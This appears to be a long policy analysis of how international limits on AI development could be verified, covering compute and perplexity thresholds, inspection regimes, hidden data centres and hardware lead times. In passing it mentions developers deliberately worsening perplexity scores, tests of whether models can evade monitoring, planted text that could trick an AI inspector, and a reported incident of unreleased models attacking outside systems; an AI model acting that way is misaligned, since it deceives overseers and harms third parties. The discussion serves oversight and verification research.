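Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find there, and they count it as support for their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because both a missing treaty and a weak one would confirm it.

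Chemical weapons, by comparison, are subject to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, even though the chemical industry is everywhere and its plants can be hard to distinguish from weapons factories. Vaynman and Volpe point out that armed forces used chemical weapons for only a narrow range of tasks, so inspections exposed few other military secrets. Companies worried about trade secrets pressed for limits on the inspections, but governments still reached agreement. A large civilian industry therefore makes verification harder but does not rule it out.

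They expect controls on AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be in use almost everywhere. This forecast applies more to rules about AI software than to rules about very large training runs. The 24 technologies they studied are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out components such as microprocessors, though they think most of what they excluded would also be hard to control. Daley puts large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, since the buildings are easy to see but the same chips do civilian and military work. Methods that reveal very little about that work, such as zero-knowledge proofs, would help inspectors tell the two uses apart, a problem that was never solved for biology.

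### What an earlier start could have changed

An earlier start was more likely to have helped the Trilateral Initiative. Both governments were willing for about five years, and the initiative's supporters spent much of that time deciding what to measure and how to hide the results. Some of this work could have been done sooner. In the 1980s, American researchers had developed the idea of an information barrier, and American and Soviet scientists had experimented with measuring a warhead on the Black Sea. If the laboratories had begun joint work on a barrier in 1990 or 1991, they might have had an authenticated machine by about 1998.

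The two countries could then have started monitoring at one storage site each while Clinton and Yeltsin were still in office. Success was far from certain, because they would first have had to settle their dispute over whole cores and melted balls, and the Russian government would have had to authorise an agreement. A first agreement might not have lasted, either. Russia suspended the separate plutonium disposal agreement in 2016 as relations worsened. But the Initiative's rules barred a country from withdrawing material it had submitted, so even a few years of operation might have put some plutonium permanently under monitoring.

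In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes, such as a new leader, can also make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. New leaders ended the Trilateral Initiative, but later leaders might have revived it, and that would have been easier with a finished verification system than with questions still unresolved.

An earlier start seems much less likely to have saved the biological protocol. VEREX reported more than a year before negotiations began, and the negotiators then had over six years and produced a full draft. Finishing the same study in 1988 would not have settled the argument about export controls or made it easier to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

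Trial inspections might have achieved more than VEREX, which was asked to assess measures. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, built a network and ran it. A similar programme for biology would have sent joint teams into vaccine factories and biodefence laboratories to find out how often the teams mistook legitimate work for a violation and how many secrets they learned by accident. The results could have weakened the objection about company secrets, or confirmed it early enough for negotiators to try something less ambitious. The Bush administration might still have rejected the protocol, but it would have had to address evidence from real inspections.

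## Training-compute limits and the risk of preparing for the wrong rule

Unlike the Group of Scientific Experts, which knew roughly what its seismic network would have to check, AI verification researchers have had to guess. Much of their early work assumed a training-compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By the end of 2026 that guess looked worse than it had two years earlier, and AI companies were proposing quite different limits.

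### Why researchers began with training compute

Training compute is easy to estimate. For most language models, a standard approximation for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. An inspector can check the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Neither method requires anyone to judge how dangerous the model is.

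Scher and Thiergart had three reasons for using a threshold as an example. The size of a pre-training run is sometimes a proxy for risk, the problem of verifying it is easy to divide into parts, and governments had already adopted thresholds, at 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 American executive order and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. Scher and Thiergart thought an ideal agreement might instead require developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but that the science was too immature for this. They also studied how to locate chips and how to verify the results of model tests, so even the early work was not all aimed at one rule.

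In August 2026 Daley still used a training-compute threshold as a reference case. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it produces evidence before the model is finished. But he called training compute "not a permanent proxy" for what a model can do.

### Better algorithms and smaller runs

A compute threshold works best if more capable models always need more computing. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for California's SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

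Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the older threshold, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Even so, a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ would have permitted most of the year's Claude releases.

Writing a lower training-compute limit is easy, but the verifier then has to find much smaller violations. Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, and a cheat is willing to train for 100 days. Suppose also that governments have failed to register 1 per cent of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents expected at the start of 2027.

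| Threshold | H100s needed for 100 days | Forbidden runs that 500,000 unregistered H100s could do at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 17 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 170 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 1,700 |

A training run just over a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues set out to cover, which is thousands of chips running for several months, and a run just over a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below that range.

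As algorithms improve, a compute limit meant to hold ability constant would have to keep falling. If the computing needed for a given result fell threefold a year, the limit would have to drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations in just over two years. A verification system that took three years to build would have to find training runs 27 times smaller than its designers had planned for. Long lead times therefore make it more urgent to start and more likely that the first specification will be out of date.

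### Ability from outside pre-training

Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024, around when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The timing suggests that both may have contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

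A threshold could cover reinforcement learning by counting all training instead of pre-training alone. That would not fix the 10²⁶ limit, because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more computing on each problem. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme, for example, took days of computing after the model's training had ended. Daley notes that such methods can add new capabilities without a new training run, so no limit on training, however low, would control them.

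The last difficulty is training spread over many sites. Without a treaty, companies prefer a few large data centres because chips at the same site can exchange data quickly. Under a treaty, anyone trying to cheat would have a reason to split the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of, for example, 5,000 chips might be used together for a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

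One remedy they favour is to limit the data that can pass in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow link to everything else. To see why this could work, suppose the link carries 1 megabyte a second. That is enough for 250,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. But conventional training across several sites requires the sites to exchange updates to the whole model, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes. One exchange would take more than nine days, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

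Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often, so the limit would need a large margin. Reinforcement learning is also harder to stop this way than pre-training, because much of its computation goes into generating attempts at problems, and the text of those attempts would fit through the slow link.

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on what pre-training achieves instead of how much computing it takes. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), recommends measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens, let *pᵢ* be the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. Then

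log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*),

which AI researchers also call the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.4 has a log-perplexity of 0.92. At 0.5, it has 0.69. Lower is better.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on training limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

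Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the limit's level, who would check it or what would follow a breach. Their text is a proposal to other laboratories and is far from being a treaty provision.

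Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a better algorithm produces a better text predictor with the same number of operations, the score improves and the limit still applies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who, speaking personally, considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

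The verifier, however, would need to see far more than chips and power meters:

- the model as it stood after pre-training, before reinforcement learning changed it;
- its score on a text that none of the developers had trained on;
- enough of the training code and data to tell whether the developer had made the score worse on purpose;
- evidence that the developer had not trained a better model elsewhere.

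A developer could also cross the limit partway through a run, so the verifier would have to test saved copies of the model during training, whereas counting chips gives earlier warning.

Even comparing scores takes some care. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first scores 0.90, while the second scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The choice of test text also matters, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble one for every company (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as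 a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Cheating is a more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might need to read the training algorithms and datasets, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. It may also be unclear whether a company is cheating if it adopts a new training objective that happens to give worse scores.

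### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

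| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses are nearly identical, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one.

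The second drawback he gives is that developers could make the number worse with almost no harm to the model. The third is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

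The figures are good evidence that loss alone is not enough, but they come from a period that may have been unusual. Thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that the company's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. A perplexity limit would have had little effect in the first period and much more in the second.

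Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its gaps, because companies could add limits on later training once they had a working standard. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit stopped companies from using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the results, could then catch up very quickly. They would therefore also limit research on pre-training algorithms.

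Kaplan would keep the sharing of loss data but add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The score and the tests require a verifier to test a company's best internal models, including ones it never releases, so he wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories.

### Limits on automated AI research

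The July letter from employees of AI companies was about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. IFP calls "pacing" a vague term and suggests a more specific version. Governments would identify research activities that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, incentives would lead it to move staff and computing towards applications or safety research. IFP leaves open which activities to cover, and whether to define them by speed or by the capabilities they are meant to produce.

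Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some idea of what a verifier would need. It describes three measures: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among different uses. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

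The first measure shows how hard the rule would be to verify. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, but the ratings behind the estimate came from Anthropic's own models. A rival government would want to see the tasks themselves, which are the company's research secrets. Even with full access, governments would dispute what counts as AI research and development. An AI agent that makes a customer's software run faster may use the same skills and chips as one that speeds up training. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar difficulty, because whether it prohibits work depends on the work's purpose.

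A narrower rule would be easier to check. Faisal reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The verifier would need to know when training ended and which model the researchers were using. It would still have to distinguish research from other internal work, but a company could avoid disputes over this by using the new model only for safety tests until the wait was over.

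### How much work carries over to another rule

Baker and colleagues give the main reply to the objection that researchers may prepare for the wrong rule. They argue that under any rule, much of the task is to identify which models, data and code an operator used, so that a verifier can run the desired tests on them. The table applies this claim to the three kinds of limit and to mandatory pre-release safety tests, assuming that each component works as intended. "Secure evaluation" means testing a secret model without letting the tester copy it.

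| Component | Cap on training compute | Cap on perplexity | Safety tests before release | Limit on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Useful | Partly useful | Partly useful | Partly useful |
| Attestation | Useful | Useful | Useful | Partly useful |
| Network taps | Useful | Partly useful | Partly useful | Partly useful |
| Recomputation | Useful | Useful | Useful | Partly useful |
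| Secure evaluation | Useless | Useful | Useful | Partly useful |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Useful | Partly useful | Useless | Partly useful |

Attestation and recomputation carry over best from one rule to another because they establish which computation was run. The same evidence can show that a training run was as large as declared, that a model with an acceptable perplexity was trained on the declared data, or that the model serving customers is the one that passed its tests. Locating chips helps to find hidden sites under any rule, but counting them directly checks compliance only with a compute cap.

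A component can become more valuable when the rule changes, as secure evaluation would if a perplexity limit replaced a compute cap. Test scores are not a reliable measure of how many operations went into training, but they are central to a perplexity limit. The zero-knowledge proof of test scores from Liang and colleagues would likewise be little help with a compute cap but could be adapted to perplexity. It would not reveal whether the developer had deliberately worsened the score.

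Baker and colleagues are therefore mostly right about the first three rules. Their claim is weaker for automated research, where every component in the table is at most partly useful. Verifiers can use the components to identify the model an AI agent runs on and the computing it uses, but not to determine reliably what the work is for. Slow links would prevent some large experiments, but not the use of AI agents to write code and plan research. Inference-only chips wouldn't prevent that use either, because running those agents is inference.

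Amodo, which is building some of these components, makes a similar distinction between general-purpose verification tools and those "narrowly tied to a single claim". Its examples of claims are that certain chips are doing only inference, that a model in use is one that has passed particular tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. The first suits a ban on large training runs, and the second suits mandatory testing or a delay like Amodei's. None of the three claims would show how much AI research the agents were doing. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most.

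### The cost of a wrong guess

Even a small amount of unfinished research could cause governments to miss a short political window. In the earlier invented case, the window is 24 months, building trust takes 5 and installation takes 15, which leaves 4 for research. If the whole research programme takes 30 months and 80 per cent of it carries over to the new rule, 6 months of work remain and governments miss the window by 2 months. To meet it, they would need about 87 per cent to carry over. The general components make governments more likely to be ready for an unexpected rule, but don't guarantee it.

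Waiting for governments to choose a rule is also risky, because the rule they choose may soon go out of date. Lawmakers had already settled on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations when better algorithms weakened it. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left regulation unable to cover the July incident involving Hugging Face, in which unreleased OpenAI models attacked outside systems. Negotiators can tell researchers what they want to check now, but they can't predict any better than researchers what will matter after the equipment is installed.

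The available checks can also influence which rule governments choose. In 1963 three governments banned the nuclear tests they could monitor from a distance and left out underground tests. If a compute cap is the only provision with working checks when an AI negotiation begins, it has a good chance of ending up in the treaty. The early research would then be less likely to go to waste, but the treaty could limit the wrong thing. As Baker and colleagues caution, verifying that a model stayed under a limit on operations does not establish that the limit addresses the danger.

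This favours starting with attestation, recomputation and secure evaluation, and asking for guidance before spending heavily on equipment that fits only one rule. Tools like inference-only chips are a difficult exception because they are both specialised and slow to produce, so governments that wait to learn whether they need them may not have them in time.

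## What could be verified at once, without new technology

Governments that want an agreement soon could send inspectors, and might not need network taps, sealed processors or cryptographic proofs. If inspectors can replace such technology, long lead times for hardware are no reason to start research early. The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. One of them, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote the 2024 lead-time estimates.

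### A treaty that relies on inspectors

The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt, which could last for decades. The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any other training above 10²² | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
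| Anything smaller | Free |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban starts below models that were near the frontier in 2025.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) would have to be in a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller groups might have to move, though their owners could keep using them remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access, and operators would need permission to move chips. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule is the main reason the plan can work without new technology, since checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing.

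The draft also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. The scale is large but not unprecedented, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras.

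If a country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. However, the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Negotiators could fix that clause, but a government could still turn inspectors away, though its refusal would at least be a warning.

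### Whether it would still be sufficient

The researchers described the draft as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. One reason is that detecting the training of a new model is much easier than checking how people use an existing one. In August 2025 the researchers thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research much, so they concentrated on training. A year later Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's research and development. A treaty signed now would probably have to monitor the use of existing models as well.

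Better algorithms also weaken the limits. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s, the largest group that could stay unmonitored, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the same chips could match that result in eight months by starting a year later. IFP thinks the rate may now be at least tenfold, which would reduce the time to 73 days. The coalition could lower its limits, but it would then have to find even smaller groups of chips.

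*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Interviews will also reveal less as AI agents do more of the research.

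### What access can replace, and its price

Scher and Thiergart make the general point that more access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, if chips are too insecure to produce trustworthy records of a training run, inspectors can read the code themselves. The host pays for this in other ways:

| What to check | With mature technology | With access | What the host gives up |
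|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are in place | Remote location checks | Counts and cameras | Foreign inspectors stay out of the building no longer |
| Work matches its description | Recomputation or cryptographic proof | Inspectors read the code and data | Trade secrets, perhaps military ones |
| Chips are not training a large model | Sealed processors beside the chips | Slow links between groups of chips, or machines switched off | Some uses of the chips, or all of them |
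| Staff are not doing banned research | No complete method | Interviews, work logs and resident auditors | Much of what the laboratory knows |

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes furthest in proposing verification without new technology. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors could identify the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are research on better models. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision. Few other proposals offer a plausible way to verify compliance with a limit on automated AI research now.

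The commentary admits that companies would become transparent to a rival country's auditors, but replies that states can steal the secrets anyway, by hacking or by bribing staff. This reply has some merit, since IFP puts Chinese models only about eight months behind the frontier, which means American know-how either leaks or is not very hard to rediscover. But theft is slow and incomplete, and a government that fails to prevent some of it has no obvious reason to hand over the rest. The commentary also points out that American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads in each other's bases. But inspectors do not learn how to build a warhead by counting it, whereas a rival might learn how to build a model by reading a laboratory's code and logs.

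In Coe and Vaynman's model, whole-lab inspection requires a very high *b*, the most access the host can safely allow. A frightening accident might persuade governments to accept that much access, but they could not count on one happening. Better verification tools would instead lower *a*, the least access that would deter cheating.

IFP replies that a reliable agreement made today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and that "pacing" could then become "a euphemism for pausing". The safety work and new applications that IFP wants to protect use the same chips as dangerous research, and often much of the same code, so an inspector who can only count machines and read power meters cannot tell the two apart.

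That reply slightly overstates the problem. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running existing models for their customers, and the coalition could allow exceptions for projects such as medical AI and self-driving cars. But inspectors would have to examine the code and data of every training run above 10²² operations, and any harmless work they could not verify would stop.

Whether verification has to wait for research therefore depends on the agreement:

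- A halt to large training runs could start with inspectors, slow links and switched-off machines. The argument from lead times does not apply to it, although governments would still have to prepare registers and train inspectors.
- A limit on the pace of research could also start now if both governments opened their laboratories completely. They would probably do so only in an emergency.
- A limit that lets development continue while each side keeps its secrets needs tools that do not yet work well enough. The argument from lead times is strongest here.

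Even the draft treaty lists verification research among the things governments should do before signing, and it would require the coalition to continue that research afterwards.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about. The draft treaty rates how well foreign governments could find chip clusters of different sizes. Its training times are shorter than those in the earlier table of compute limits because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic.

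| H100s in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellite images | Monitoring of electricity use | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Year 2 |

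The last row does not fit the treaty's own 120-day deadline, which suggests that the deadline is unrealistic for small groups.

Large sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and a data centre with 100,000 of them needs power lines that satellites can see. A government might disguise a data centre as another building that uses a lot of electricity, so the draft suggests sending inspectors into aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

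Smaller sites are a serious problem. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, and they think a state could probably hide them. One such hidden site could exceed the draft's limit in less than a week. The world already had about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, so two years later the same computing would need only about 2.3 megawatts.

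Raising the limit to 10²⁶ operations would make violations a hundred times larger and much easier to detect. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, so the treaty would allow much of the development it was meant to stop.

AI Frontiers' commentary proposes searching for hidden projects by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips that companies declare. This should work well for new chips if, as Scher guesses, about three factories make the main processors for all of them. It works less well for chips that are already unaccounted for. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would fill 20 sites of 5,000 chips each.

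Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements to other methods. They point out that someone could put a data centre under water or spread the work over many small buildings. But hiding a data centre in an unusual place might mean hiring one of the few companies able to do the job, which would give more people a chance to reveal it.

Whistleblowers and interviews can help expose a secret site of any size, provided enough people know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has told the inspectors, so that they can recognise a lie. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees. If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people reports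 it that year is 99 per cent. With 50 people it is 22 per cent, and it would be lower in practice because a government would choose those 50 for their loyalty.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. They have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency to violations it had not found. IFP expects them to do much of the verification if an agreement comes before the technology is ready, and it wants American agencies to start mapping foreign AI chips now. But agencies can have difficulty proving a violation, because one that learns of a hidden site from a spy may be unable to show other governments the evidence without exposing the spy.

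All these methods work best against large, long-running projects. They would give reasonable assurance that nobody was secretly building a data centre with 100,000 chips. They could make cheating on the draft's much lower limits risky, but could not rule it out.

### Could the hardware come too late?

Some AI companies expect to automate their research before much of the verification hardware could be ready. The table compares Scher and Thiergart's lead times, counted from December 2026, with forecasts that IFP collected.

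| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI may be able to build its successor by itself, according to Dario Amodei in January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Secure processors and enclosures are ready to add to existing chips | December 2027 to December 2029 |
| OpenAI has a "true automated researcher", its stated aim | March 2028 |
| New chips with stronger security make up most of the stock | December 2028 to December 2031 |
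| AI can do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks, in a simple model by METR | By 2032 |

OpenAI's date is 15 months away. Add-on processors could be ready by then only if the work went almost as fast as Scher and Thiergart think possible, and both governments would still have to trust and install them. New chips would not be ready until at least nine months after that date.

The companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, and their forecasts may be too early. Even if research is fully automated, an agreement in 2030 might still have plenty to limit. IFP notes that shortages of computing power, or diminishing returns to research, could mean that automation only keeps progress going at its present rate.

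If progress speeds up sharply, hardware that arrives late may also be too weak. Security planners now treat a spying operation with about 1,000 people as the most serious kind of threat. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a future operation might look more like 100,000 AI systems, each as good as a human expert. Still more capable systems might break the cryptography or make chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. Scher and Thiergart think that designing for such an opponent today is probably futile.

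This is a good reason not to rely on hardware alone, but a weaker reason to abandon it, because inspectors could enforce a halt while engineers finished the tools. AI Frontiers' commentary predicts that the inspections it proposes would allow years for this work. Suppose governments impose a halt in March 2028 and secure hardware takes four years to develop and install. If work on the hardware starts in December 2026, they can relax the inspections and shutdowns in December 2030. If it starts with the halt, they have to wait until March 2032. The treaty is possible either way, but the early start shortens the period of intrusive inspections and idle machines by 15 months.

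### Where AI would save time

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in 2024, when AI could do much less of the research. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. In one project IFP describes, Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent.

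The attack on the HAWK signature scheme is a closer parallel to verification work, since a researcher and an AI model needed 60 hours to find a weakness that experts had missed in two years of review. But IFP cautions that progress on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems, may not carry over to messier tasks.

Some verification research has checkable answers, because an expert can state the goal precisely and a computer can test the result. AI could write a computer-checked proof that the software on a guarantee processor does only what its specification allows, or help compare a scan of a chip with the published design. It could also find bugs like the one in the zkLLM code. American and Chinese engineers could each run the proof checker on their own machines, so neither side would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This would save research time and some of the time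 needed to build confidence.

A proof covers only what its specification describes. The 2025 attack on server memory worked because the chip makers had left physical attacks out of their threat model, and a perfect proof about the software would not have prevented it. AI would do little to shorten year-long tests of enclosures or the months a chip spends in the factory. A security service that accepts a proof about a chip design still has to decide whether the chips in a rival's data centre match that design.

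An example with invented numbers shows how much these slower steps matter. Suppose that AI makes the research ten times faster and changes nothing else:

| Hardware | Research | Testing, trust, manufacture and installation | Original total | Total with faster research | Ready, if work starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on processor | 15 months | 9 months | 24 months | 10.5 months | Autumn 2027 |
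| New chip | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months | About 26 months | Early 2029 |

The add-on now beats OpenAI's date, while the new chip still misses it by almost a year.

AI could also reduce how much an inspection reveals. IFP describes an AI inspector that would read a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. This would need no new chips. But a company might plant text that tricks the AI into giving the wrong answer, and both governments would have to trust the model and the machine it runs on.

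Companies would use the same AI to speed up the research that a treaty is meant to limit, so the deadline could also come sooner. Chip factories would not speed up to match, so add-ons and AI inspectors would be more likely than new chips to be ready in time.

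## The 2026 calls for verification research and who is asking

Whether any of these tools are ready in time depends partly on who wants them and how clearly those people can say what the tools are for. In 2026, employees of AI companies, American think tanks, and a group of Chinese and Western researchers took up verification. The American and Chinese governments also began to discuss AI risks, but they have not publicly named a limit on AI development whose compliance they would like to verify.

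### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of about 150 words. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

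The letter is a request for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. It doesn't mention verification, China or a treaty. Amodo, which builds verification tools, takes the technical part of the request to mean verification. That reading is natural, since rivals are unlikely to slow down together if they can't check on each other, but it also suits Amodo.

One version of the letter had 1,171 signatories, and IFP later counted more than 1,300. They include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, who run much of the research that a limit would restrict. They signed as employees and commented in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit their companies. None of the first 20 signatories listed works for a Chinese company.

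The signatories don't all want the same thing. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow down, which goes further than the letter. The letter's short, general request could attract both of them, but it isn't specific enough for an engineer to know what to build.

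IFP similarly criticizes the letter for giving no specific justification for its claims and for making a request that many different policies would satisfy. When IFP examined the claims itself, it found measurable support for the first, that AI is taking over more and more AI research. The claims that this is dangerous, and that pacing is a good response, rested more on qualitative arguments.

The Center for American Progress, another think tank, was more enthusiastic. It argued that efforts to control AI are short of time rather than chips, energy or money, and wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement after their September dialogue.

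By September some company leaders were asking for more than the July letter had. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. ChinaTechNews's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that the next day Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation might be necessary. The July letter had not requested the slowdown he rejected, but he also gave no sign of wanting the option to slow down.

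### The Institute for Progress plan

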